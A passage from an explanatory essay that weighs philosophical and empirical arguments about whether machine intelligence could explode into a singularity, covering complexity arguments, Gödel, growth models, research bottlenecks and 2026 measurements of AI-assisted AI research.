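2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, people need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

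Landgrebe and Smith then argue that the singularity is impossible too. A machine trying to build a more intelligent successor would need human help at first, so it would have to persuade people to help it, and only an AGI could do that. The persuasion step is weak, because AI companies already ask their models to write code and need no persuading. Landgrebe and Smith kept the core of the argument in their 2025 second edition.

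Landgrebe and Smith use "impossible" to mean mathematically impossible, like a program that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which would break a well-tested law of physics. But nobody has found a perpetual motion machine in nature, whereas brains exist, and Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable law against modelling a brain. They rely on a survey of existing methods and on the judgement of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that complex systems will never be mathematically tractable.

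Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lists the seven properties by which they recognise a complex system.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | Elements, and even kinds of element, come and go |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different elements play different roles, which may change |
| Force overlay | Several of the basic physical forces act together |
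| Non-ergodicity | Averages do not reveal the path the system will take |
| Drivenness | Energy from outside keeps the system from settling down |
| Context-dependence | The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing |
| Chaos | Small differences at the start can become large ones later |

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, concentrate on non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all the possible histories. For a quantity *X* that changes with time,

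$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

They illustrate the opposite case with a gamble devised by Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The factors average 1.05, which suggests growth of 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times what she started with, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with £100, the typical player has about 52 pence after 100 rounds, but a few enormous winners raise the expected average to more than £13,000.

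Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training reduces a model's average error on a set of examples. The usual guarantee that the model will also do well on new cases holds only if those cases come from the same distribution as the examples, meaning that each kind of case turns up equally often in both. Human life keeps producing new kinds of case, so a low error in training does not guarantee a low error in the future.

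Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantee, but a machine can succeed without one. People also learn from the past, and no theorem guarantees that they will cope with the future. Mathematics can also describe some non-ergodic processes, since Peters's gamble is non-ergodic and simple arithmetic describes it completely. They acknowledge that real complex systems are much harder to model than the gamble, but if those systems are impossible to model, non-ergodicity alone cannot be the reason.

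Another difficulty is that they define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and say that the brain has this ability. If so, at least one physical system already does what they think no machine can do, and evolution produced it without a mathematical model. They can answer that evolution is not engineering, but the developers of a language model do not design its abilities one by one either. The developers choose how it will learn and often discover afterwards what it can do.

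### Could a computer simulate a brain anyway?

Some physicalists reply to Landgrebe and Smith with the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. It holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch meant a quantum computer, because ordinary computers cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems. If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could in theory simulate the brain.

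Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is an unproven conjecture and gives no method for obtaining the model. A simulation would require the right equations, the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, and the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. They claim that people cannot get all this, not that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if they could.

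This reply makes their claim sound more like a judgement about feasibility than a mathematical result. Nobody can measure so many particles today, and a perfect measurement may be physically impossible. But Chalmers asks only for an emulation that reproduces approximate patterns of behaviour, which may not require knowing the state of every particle.

They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict what happens in an open environment. That is true, but people cannot predict it either. Their own definition of AGI includes any machine that copes with the world about as well as people do.

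Landgrebe and Smith also discuss the theorem that a neural network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as anyone likes. They point out that the theorem does not show that training will find the right network, and that it assumes a fixed function, whereas the demands of human life keep changing. They are right that it does not prove that AGI is possible, but it does make it harder to argue that networks are too simple to represent what a brain does.

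### Hurricanes and drum machines

Simon grants, for the sake of argument, that nobody can adequately model every complex system. He objects that Landgrebe and Smith use "emulation" in two senses. Nobody can model a particular hurricane well enough to predict days in advance which houses it will hit, but people can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, it may be impossible to build a copy of a particular person that would make every hard choice as that person would, but an AGI only has to have human-level intelligence.

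He compares this to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine and sampler. It could not reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer, but the Wu-Tang Clan made music with it. Someone who denied that this was music would have to show that what the machine left out was essential to music. Likewise, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that whatever a computer leaves out of the brain is essential to intelligence.

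The objection is less reassuring about uploading, which aims to preserve a particular person. If an upload were bound to make different choices from the original, it would be less clear that the original had survived. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, does not think this rules out survival, because someone can change and remain the same person.

Simon also questions how well people cope with complex systems. They do worse than someone with an accurate model of the weather or the stock market would. They pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella because they don't know which they will need, and most investors fail to beat the market. If coping only means getting by with rules of thumb, a computer could do that too.

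Landgrebe and Smith give the motion of three or more bodies under gravity as an example of mathematical impossibility, because it generally has no exact closed-form solution. Simon points out that approximate models were still good enough for NASA to hit and redirect an asteroid 160 metres across and 7 million miles away. Although he accepts that this does not show that a good enough approximation always exists, it does show that the lack of an exact solution is not enough to prove that something can't be done.

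He also doubts that computers are confined to simple behaviour. The Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to a few rules, can produce patterns so complex that people have to run it to see what will happen. Neural networks also have several of the seven properties while learning. For example, small differences in training can lead a network to settle into different states. Simon ends his review of a book subtitled *Artificial Intelligence without Fear* by saying that he is "still afraid".

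Rapaport adds that there is no generic brain to emulate. Human intelligence covers a range, and an AGI only has to fall within it. He notes that a textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on describes complex systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the view that nobody will ever understand them. They reply that "algorithmic" here refers to natural processes that follow laws, not to programs that people could write. Even on that reading, the textbook is more optimistic than Landgrebe and Smith are.

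Emulating a brain is still difficult in practice, however. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) gives the example of a roundworm with only 302 neurons. Scientists had mapped all the connections between the neurons but still could not model the worm's behaviour, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone will emulate a human brain soon. The anonymous reviewer also suggests that Landgrebe and Smith, without intending to, may have shown that complexity could prevent people from ever proving that intelligent machines are safe. It may not prevent people from building the machines, because people often build things they do not understand.

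### Testing "never" against current AI

Later evidence counts against an earlier version of the argument. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that AGI is impossible because there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue, and without one no program can emulate that behavior. Language models have since held five-minute conversations in which judges took them for people. Either such a mathematical model is possible, or a program can emulate much of dialogue without one. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that five minutes of chat is a small part of what people do with language, and they still describe language models as partial models.

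In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith turned to benchmarks, the standard tests that AI developers use to measure progress. They cite an audit by OpenAI of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. The audit examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including checks that rejected correct solutions. Several models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, so high scores were partly misleading. But Landgrebe and Smith concede that a faulty benchmark does not show that machines lack the ability it was supposed to measure, and that such faults do not prove their thesis.

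Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests built from constantly renewed material, which developers cannot use in training, will show that machines do not become intelligent. They argue that machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training material. Forecasting contests are close to such a test, since nobody can train a model on events that have not happened yet, and politics and markets are good examples of what Landgrebe and Smith call complex systems. AI systems already do about as well as professional forecasters. Their proofs of open conjectures were not in any training material either, although Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is much more orderly than human life.

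### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

Landgrebe and Smith think the obstacle is that people cannot model the brain. According to an older argument, the brain does something no computer could ever do. Its two best-known defenders are the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who published it in 1961, and Roger Penrose, who developed his own version. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes them both.

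They rely on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which consist of axioms and fixed rules for deriving theorems. Let F be a formal system that is strong enough for simple arithmetic. Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If there were a proof of G in F, there would also be a proof in F that such a proof existed, which contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, it therefore cannot prove G. But that is exactly what G states, so G is true. Lucas argues:

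1. Every machine is an instance of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine cannot, whichever machine it is.

The weak step is the claim that she can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that much too:

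$$F \vdash \mathrm{Con}(F) \rightarrow G, \qquad \text{but if } F \text{ is consistent, } F \nvdash G$$

Here ⊢ means "proves", ⊬ means "does not prove", and Con(F) is the statement that F is consistent. To go further than the machine, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. She may know this about a simple system, but if F completely described her own mathematical reasoning, she would have to know that her reasoning could never lead to a contradiction, and it is hard to see how she could be sure. Simon also doubts that people can recognise the truth of G for every consistent system, and Chalmers thinks arguments of this kind fail.

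Other uses of the theorem are less persuasive. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* replies to Lucas that an AI is distinct from the computer it runs on. This does not help, because Lucas could apply his argument to the program instead. *Machine Consciousness as Pseudoscience* (2024) cites Gödel to support the view that no computer could be conscious, but people are conscious and cannot prove every truth of arithmetic either.

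Even if Lucas were right, little would follow about an intelligence explosion. A machine could be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence and still design better computers than any engineer. AI systems have proved conjectures, which shows how much mathematics a machine can do without the special insight Lucas attributes to people. This does not refute him, since he never denied that machines can prove theorems.

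### Bringsjord and noncomputational machines

In the 2012 symposium, Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers cannot create machines of a more powerful class. He also argued that people belong to that more powerful class and AI does not, so AI can never reach the human level.

Chalmers replied that Bringsjord's paper gives no argument for placing people in that class, and that the arguments from Gödel's theorem, which Bringsjord had used elsewhere, do not show that they belong there. He also argued that an ordinary computer might be able to create a more powerful machine. The theory of computation limits what a computer can create with its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs, but a computer that controlled robots could also use natural processes. A baker cannot raise dough herself, but she can follow a recipe that tells her to add yeast. Similarly, a computer could follow ordinary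 instructions for assembling a device that did something no computer can do, if physics allows such a device.

His last reply, that engineers could use whatever unusual physical process the brain relies on, also applies to Penrose. An ordinary quantum computer would not be enough, because it can compute only what a Turing machine could compute given enough time. Engineers would need to find the process that Penrose believes in and learn to control it.

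That could take much longer than Chalmers's "within centuries", and it would mean that no ordinary computer could fully emulate a brain. But it would not justify the claim that a singularity will never occur. For that, a critic would also have to explain why the process can occur in brains but not in anything people could build. A critic who explains this by saying that the process is not part of nature has given up naturalism.

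## Whether machine self-improvement would speed up or level off

A critic does not need a theory of the mind to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. Even if engineers can build a machine as intelligent as a person, and that machine can design a better one, each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and progress may slow down long before it reaches superintelligence. Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings a proportionate gain in design ability, implies that progress will not slow down too soon.

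### The growth model

A common way to model self-improvement is to suppose that the rate of improvement depends on the intelligence a system already has. If *I* is its intelligence and *t* is time, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,I^{\,r}$$

The constant *k* sets the initial pace, and the exponent *r* determines how much a gain in intelligence speeds up further gains. When intelligence doubles, the rate of improvement rises by about 41 per cent if *r* is ½, doubles if *r* is 1 and quadruples if *r* is 2. The table shows three systems that start at 100 and at first improve by 10 per cent a year.

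| | *r* = ½ | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 110.3 | 110.5 | 111.1 |
| After 5 years | 156 | 165 | 200 |
| After 9 years | 210 | 246 | 1,000 |
| After 50 years | 1,225 | About 14,800 | None, since it becomes infinite in year 10 |
| Time to reach 100 times the start | 180 years | 46 years | 9.9 years |

If *r* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as intelligence rises. If *r* equals 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. If *r* is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and intelligence becomes infinite on a definite date, which would be a singularity in the strict sense. With an initial growth rate *g*, that date is 1/((*r* − 1)*g*) years away. If *g* is 10% a year, the date is ten years away when *r* is 2 and 100 years away when *r* is 1.1.

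None of these systems levels off. An exponent between 0 and 1 makes progress slower, but intelligence still eventually passes every finite level. A critic who claims that machines will never become superintelligent therefore has to show either that intelligence has a ceiling or that the exponent is so low that people would give up first.

In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that the infinite values depend on treating improvement as continuous. AI systems improve in cycles, and training a new model can take months. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so intelligence cannot become infinite by then. It could still grow faster than any exponential. Reaching infinity would require cycle times to shrink towards zero quickly enough, as in the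 speed explosion, and Ord thinks they are very unlikely to do so.

### Steady gains and shrinking gains

Counting in generations makes the disagreement easier to see. Start at 100 and let each machine be 10 per cent better than the last. The series runs 110, 121, 133.1 and so on, and it passes 1,000 in the 25th generation. Now suppose that the gains are 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, halving every time. This series runs 110, 115, 117.5, and after *n* generations it has reached

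$$100 + 20\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^{n}}\right)$$

This series never passes 120, even if the machines improve themselves forever. The first generation is the same in both series, so someone who had seen only that improvement could not tell which series it belonged to.

Shrinking gains can still add up without limit, however. If the *n*th gain were 10/*n*, giving gains of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and so on, the total would eventually pass any level, though doubling the starting level would take more than 12,000 generations.

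McDermott objected in the 2012 symposium that Chalmers's machines might form a series like the one whose gains halve each generation, so that it never reaches 120. Chalmers's definitions exclude such a series by requiring a fixed minimum step, δ. If δ is one point, for example, the series fails at the fifth generation, which adds only 0.625. But Chalmers still has to show that each machine, all the way to superintelligence, can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ.

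McDermott also argued that no method of improving AI works without limit. Chalmers agreed that a single method would probably not be enough, but he expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new ones. He compared this to leaping to a higher hill, since a climber who only walks uphill gets stuck on the nearest hilltop. He again needs to prove that the machines could always find a higher hill within reach.

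### Moore's law, turkeys and S-curves

Floridi raised a similar doubt about computing power in his 2015 article. Singularitarians often appeal to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Floridi replied that components can get only so small before they melt, and that exponential growth over one period need not continue forever. He quoted a joke from *The Economist* about the average turkey, which had grown from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30. If the trend continued, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000.

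Floridi pointed out that growth often follows an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then flattens. The standard equation for such a curve adds a ceiling, *K*:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,I\left(1 - \frac{I}{K}\right)$$

When *I* is 1 per cent of the ceiling *K*, the system still grows at 99 per cent of the rate it would have without a ceiling. Early measurements therefore give very little information about where the ceiling is.

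Thorstad gives an example of faster-than-exponential growth that also ended. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model fitted population growth with a curve that became infinite in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion, and growth has been slowing for decades.

Chalmers does not expect intelligence to grow forever, which is the view that S-curves count against. His argument needs growth to continue only until machines are superintelligent, and an S-curve could flatten just above the human level or a thousand times higher. We know why turkeys cannot grow as big as planets, but nobody has found a comparable reason for intelligence to stop near the human level.

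### Speed and intelligence

Even if computing power exploded, intelligence might not. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of simulated people. If engineers kept using more computing power to speed up the whole simulation, outside observers would eventually be unable to follow events in it. The inhabitants would notice no change in their own lives, though the outside world would seem to slow down, and none of them would have become more intelligent.

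If the engineers sped up only the minds, each person would have more time to think between events and should make better decisions. Hutter suspects that this benefit has a limit, because thinking longer does not supply more information.

Hutter also considers whether intelligence has a maximum. In noughts and crosses it does, since a player who never makes a mistake cannot improve. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although no computer could work it out in practice. Hutter and a colleague defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave every possible agent a score between 0 and 1, so intelligence can't explode on this scale. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could fully run.

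This result depends partly on the scale. Converting each score *s* to 1/(1 − *s*) turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000, which looks like an explosion. Hutter thinks the original scale is more natural for chess, but tiny differences in score might still decide which agents dominate the world. He doubts that people are already near the maximum, though he cannot rule it out. He agrees with Chalmers on most points, so he is cautioning readers about what "explosion" means more than arguing against one.

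In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) was more sceptical about runaway growth. He expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he thought people might have to do much of the programming themselves and doubted that there would be a singularity.

Walsh argues that performing a task well is different from improving one's ability to learn it, and he considers this one of his strongest arguments. A program that gets better at recognising speech does not improve the algorithm it learns with. When he wrote, all the improvements to deep learning had been made by people. He sees the same difference in humans, who can learn a particular skill much more easily than they can become better learners in general. This was a good argument about the programs of 2016, but it is weaker for a system whose task is AI research, because improving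 learning algorithms is part of that task.

Walsh also questions why the human level should be a tipping point. Believers can answer that people are the only creatures known to design intelligent machines, so a machine that matched them could do the same. Walsh replies that this assumes people are intelligent enough to build a machine that could start an intelligence explosion, which is the point in dispute.

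Walsh also argues from computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require. For some problems, the work doubles with each item added, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items. Walsh admits that AI usually relies on shortcuts that work well enough in practice. Human engineers have also improved AI despite facing the same hard problems. Complexity may limit what a superintelligence could do, but it gives little reason to think that machines would stop improving at about our level.

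### Thorstad on ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad makes the most detailed case against fast growth. He argues that sustained, accelerating growth would be so unusual that believers need very strong evidence for it, and that they have not provided it. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and he does not say that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible.

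Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest take longer and longer to catch. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent vastly more on research. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems that remain and not from who is working on them.

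Moore's law also illustrates the best reply to Thorstad, because chips kept improving while ideas got harder to find. The industry added researchers faster than the problems became more difficult. If the researchers are programs, a company can add more of them by copying them. Ord explains how economists model this. Let *A* be the level of technology and *L* the amount of research labour:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

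Here *c* is a constant, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. With a fixed number of researchers and a positive β, growth is slower than exponential. But suppose *A* is the efficiency of AI software and AI does all the research. Doubling efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in step with *A*, and the exponent on *A* becomes 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.25, and growth accelerates even though each idea is harder to find than the last.

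A reader made this objection under Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper. Someone replied that Thorstad offers diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, not as a decisive obstacle. That describes the paper fairly, but it doesn't settle the important question of whether ideas become harder to find faster than AI can supply researchers to look for them.

Thorstad next considers bottlenecks. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process almost instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better AI may depend on new chip factories, mines and power stations, which take time to build. Another commenter on Harris's page replied that developers can often work around a shortage, for example by looking for algorithms that need less data. Such substitutions make a complete halt less likely, but they take time to find.

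Physical limits are harder to avoid. Thorstad notes that the smallest parts of the best transistors are about ten atoms wide, that densely packed circuits overheat, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Today's way of building chips will therefore probably stop improving. Hutter agrees that physics limits computation, but thinks present computers are so far from those limits that enormous change could come first.

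Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites research in which exponential increases in computing power produced only steady gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and other tasks.

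Ord explains that the chess example is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every few years is improving steadily in rating but exponentially in odds. Thorstad can fairly ask believers which scale they mean, but he can't use the rating alone to show that progress is slow.

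### The case for fast growth

Thorstad is most persuasive on the evidence that Chalmers and Bostrom offer for fast growth. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Even if returns were high then, they may not stay high through many generations of machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design a computer, so design ability does not simply rise with intelligence.

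Bostrom's argument, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), divides the effort that goes into improving a system, which he calls optimisation power, by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

In the growth model, *r* is 1 if a system supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, and the difficulty stays constant. Bostrom also considers a case in which the difficulty is proportional to 1/*I*, so it falls as intelligence rises. In that case *r* is 2, and intelligence becomes infinite after a finite time (18 months in his example).

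Bostrom appealed to Moore's law to argue that improvement becomes less difficult over time. He supposed that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort rose enormously, and that more capacity did not mean proportionately more intelligence. The history of chips therefore suggests that improvement has become more difficult.

Bostrom also describes ways AI might improve quickly. Programmers might simplify the first emulated brain to make it run faster, or train a system on the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds these plausible but thinks the gains would soon run out. He adds that people already have access to the Library of Congress, and it has not made them superintelligent. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight about software might be enough to cause an intelligence explosion, but Thorstad says this only restates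 the hope that one will happen.

These criticisms show that Chalmers and Bostrom had not established that growth would be fast, but they do not show that it will be slow. Thorstad's evidence comes mostly from drugs, farming and hardware, so evidence about AI software is more relevant.

### Returns to software research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the number of chips stayed fixed. In their example, an AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two such AIs.

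Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AIs would finish the first in three months, and four AIs would finish the second in four and a half, so progress slows. If the doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Progress accelerates, and if the pattern never changed, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, but growth accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last.

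To apply this to real software, Eth and Davidson estimate its returns to research, meaning the number of times software doubles in performance when the total research done so far doubles. If returns stay above 1, progress accelerates. This number is not the exponent in the growth model, but there is a simple connection between them. If ρ is the return and AI does all the research on fixed chips,

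$$r = 2 - \frac{1}{\rho}$$

so *r* is above 1 exactly when ρ is.

The research group Epoch AI estimated returns of 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for chess programs and 1.1 for a common type of optimisation software. Eth and Davidson thought these figures missed several kinds of improvement, such as new abilities, and guessed that the true value for AI software was between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers would not have additional chips. In the growth model, that range corresponds to values of *r* from 0, which means growth in a straight line, to 1.5, which means an explosion.

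The data are inconclusive and poor. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also gives estimates on both sides of 1, and describes the available measures of research effort and results as very imperfect. Eth and Davidson often had to rely on the number of researchers in a field, which does not measure how good they were.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether more thought can make up for limited computing power in AI research. If it cannot, millions of AI systems doing research would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Hutter also thought an intelligence explosion was implausible with fixed computing power, even if algorithms improved. Eth and Davidson respond that better algorithms reduce the computing power experiments need, and that small experiments can often predict the results of large ones. Past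 data cannot easily settle the question because computing power grew throughout the period when software improved.

Machines might improve a great deal even if progress slowed down. Eth and Davidson calculate that with returns of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, AI software would become about 30 times as capable within a year. Each doubling would take 35 per cent longer than the last, but people living through that year might not describe the slowdown as levelling off.

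### Measurements from 2026

By 2026 researchers could study AI's effect on AI research directly. The nonprofit evaluator METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate was 1.9 times on an index that combines many benchmarks.

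METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, with considerable uncertainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This is direct evidence of the feedback Good predicted, in which AI helps to improve AI, although people were still in charge of the work.

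Anthropic employees using the best internal model reported much larger gains, estimating in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual speedups don't measure the company's. If the estimate was even roughly right, the difference between 12 and 2 would suggest that Thorstad's bottlenecks are real, since faster individual work had not sped up the company's progress as much.

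METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate real progress, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish says publishing it would have shown competitors how to go faster, but he accepts that removing it makes METR's work harder to check. The acceleration is much clearer in models Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi says the released models, taken alone, could reflect a single jump in ability.

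According to Infobae, METR heard that research at Anthropic advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous work, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Fully automating some of the research would not speed it up much by itself. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.33 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly.

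Choosing which experiments to run is one task that might remain a human bottleneck. Eth and Davidson suggested that AI systems could do it well by concentrating on the most promising ideas and stopping each experiment once the important results were in. If they are right, a shortage of chips would slow research less than the restaurant comparison implies. But this was a prediction, made in 2025, and people still controlled the research when METR studied Anthropic.

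According to thezvi, a naive extrapolation from METR's findings suggests that AI may be less than a year from improving itself without human help, though the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could slow progress. Floridi's turkey example is a good reason for caution, since a trend that has lasted a year may not last another.

Hardware could still slow progress, as Thorstad expects. He reported in 2024 that many forecasters thought Moore's law would end this decade, and that most of the others thought it had already ended. METR's finding rules out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration, but it does not show that AI would keep improving quickly if computing power stopped growing.

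None of this establishes that an explosion has begun. If the pace of progress doubles once and then holds steady, growth is faster but does not keep accelerating. Ord describes a possible future in which AI raises progress from a human pace to a much faster machine pace, which lasts for a while before levelling off. The measurements from 2026 fit the beginning of that future, of an explosion, or of an S-curve that flattens next year. Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from growth over a limited period without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

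The same measurements make it harder to argue that the singularity will never occur. When Walsh wrote in 2016, a sceptic could say that no AI had contributed much to improving AI, but in 2026 a sceptic has to accept that this feedback exists and argue that it will weaken before machines become superintelligent. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, though it had little confidence in that judgement. The feedback may well weaken after that, but anyone who says "never" needs a reason to think that it will weaken before machines become superintelligent and that no later method will strengthen it again.

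## The charges of disguised religion and of distraction

Some critics of the singularity focus more on the people who believe in it than on whether it will happen. They accuse believers of holding a religious faith, practising pseudoscience and drawing attention away from real harms. Even if all these accusations were fair, machines could still become superintelligent, because people can hold a true belief for bad reasons.

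### The "Church of Singularitarians"

In his 2022 article, Floridi assigns believers to a "Church of Singularitarians" and lists the religious elements of their view: a fight between good and evil, an approaching apocalypse, a need to act before it is too late, and the possibility of salvation. He thinks the message spreads easily because digital technology already makes people anxious about their jobs and about cybercrime. He calls the result "a digital opiate for the masses". He also assigns the AItheists to a church, because he thinks their view is a faith too.

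Scholars of religion have worked out the comparison in more detail. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) trace the movement mainly to the roboticist Hans Moravec and to Kurzweil, who popularised Moravec's ideas. Geraci calls it "Apocalyptic AI" and argues that it borrows its structure from texts such as the Book of Revelation.

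| Theme | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A divided universe | Good against evil | Mind against body, machine against biology |
| Alienation | The faithful suffer under oppressors | Biological minds learn slowly and die |
| A new world | God creates a perfect world | Computation spreads across the universe |
| Transformed people | The righteous rise in glorified bodies | People upload their minds into machines |

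Even the order of events is similar. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the old world ends and the New Jerusalem appears. In Apocalyptic AI, technology first creates a paradise on Earth, and then machines replace biological life.

Kurzweil invites the comparison with religion. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he extends his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang and forward to a time when intelligence fills the universe. He calls the singularity our "destiny". In a documentary about his life, he answered the question of whether God exists with "Not yet." In *Is Transhumanism a Sham?*, the French researchers Tritsch and Mariani call him the "high priest" of the movement.

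A religious motive behind the forecast of a singularity would not make it false. Isaac Newton thought the order of the solar system revealed God's design, and that doesn't count against his law of gravity. But people more easily believe what they hope for, so a religious motive is a reason to check someone's reasoning carefully. This applies to Kurzweil, who hopes to live forever.

Floridi himself considers climate change "our biggest existential threat". Like believers in the singularity, people who warn about climate change describe an approaching catastrophe, say that the present generation has a special duty and urge it to act before it is too late. Floridi accepts their warnings because scientists have evidence for them. His case against belief in the singularity must therefore depend on his claim that believers have no evidence, rather than on the religious features he lists.

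The comparison also fits some believers much better than others. An intelligence explosion does not require a mind separate from the body, discontent with biology, a paradise or uploading. When the philosopher Eric Steinhart wrote about theological forerunners of the singularity for the 2012 symposium, Chalmers similarly noticed that very few of the works Steinhart discussed were about intelligent beings that in turn create even more intelligent beings. Geraci's comparison explains a lot about where the hope of uploading came from, but much less about Good's argument.

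### The charge of pseudoscience

*Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), by the French AI researcher and philosopher Ganascia, treats the singularity as a myth that borrows the authority of science. The publisher describes the idea as a new millenarianism, a belief that a new age is about to transform the world. Ganascia wrote in The UNESCO Courier (2018) that researchers probably chose the name "artificial intelligence" for its striking effect, and that the term's success sometimes rests on a misunderstanding.

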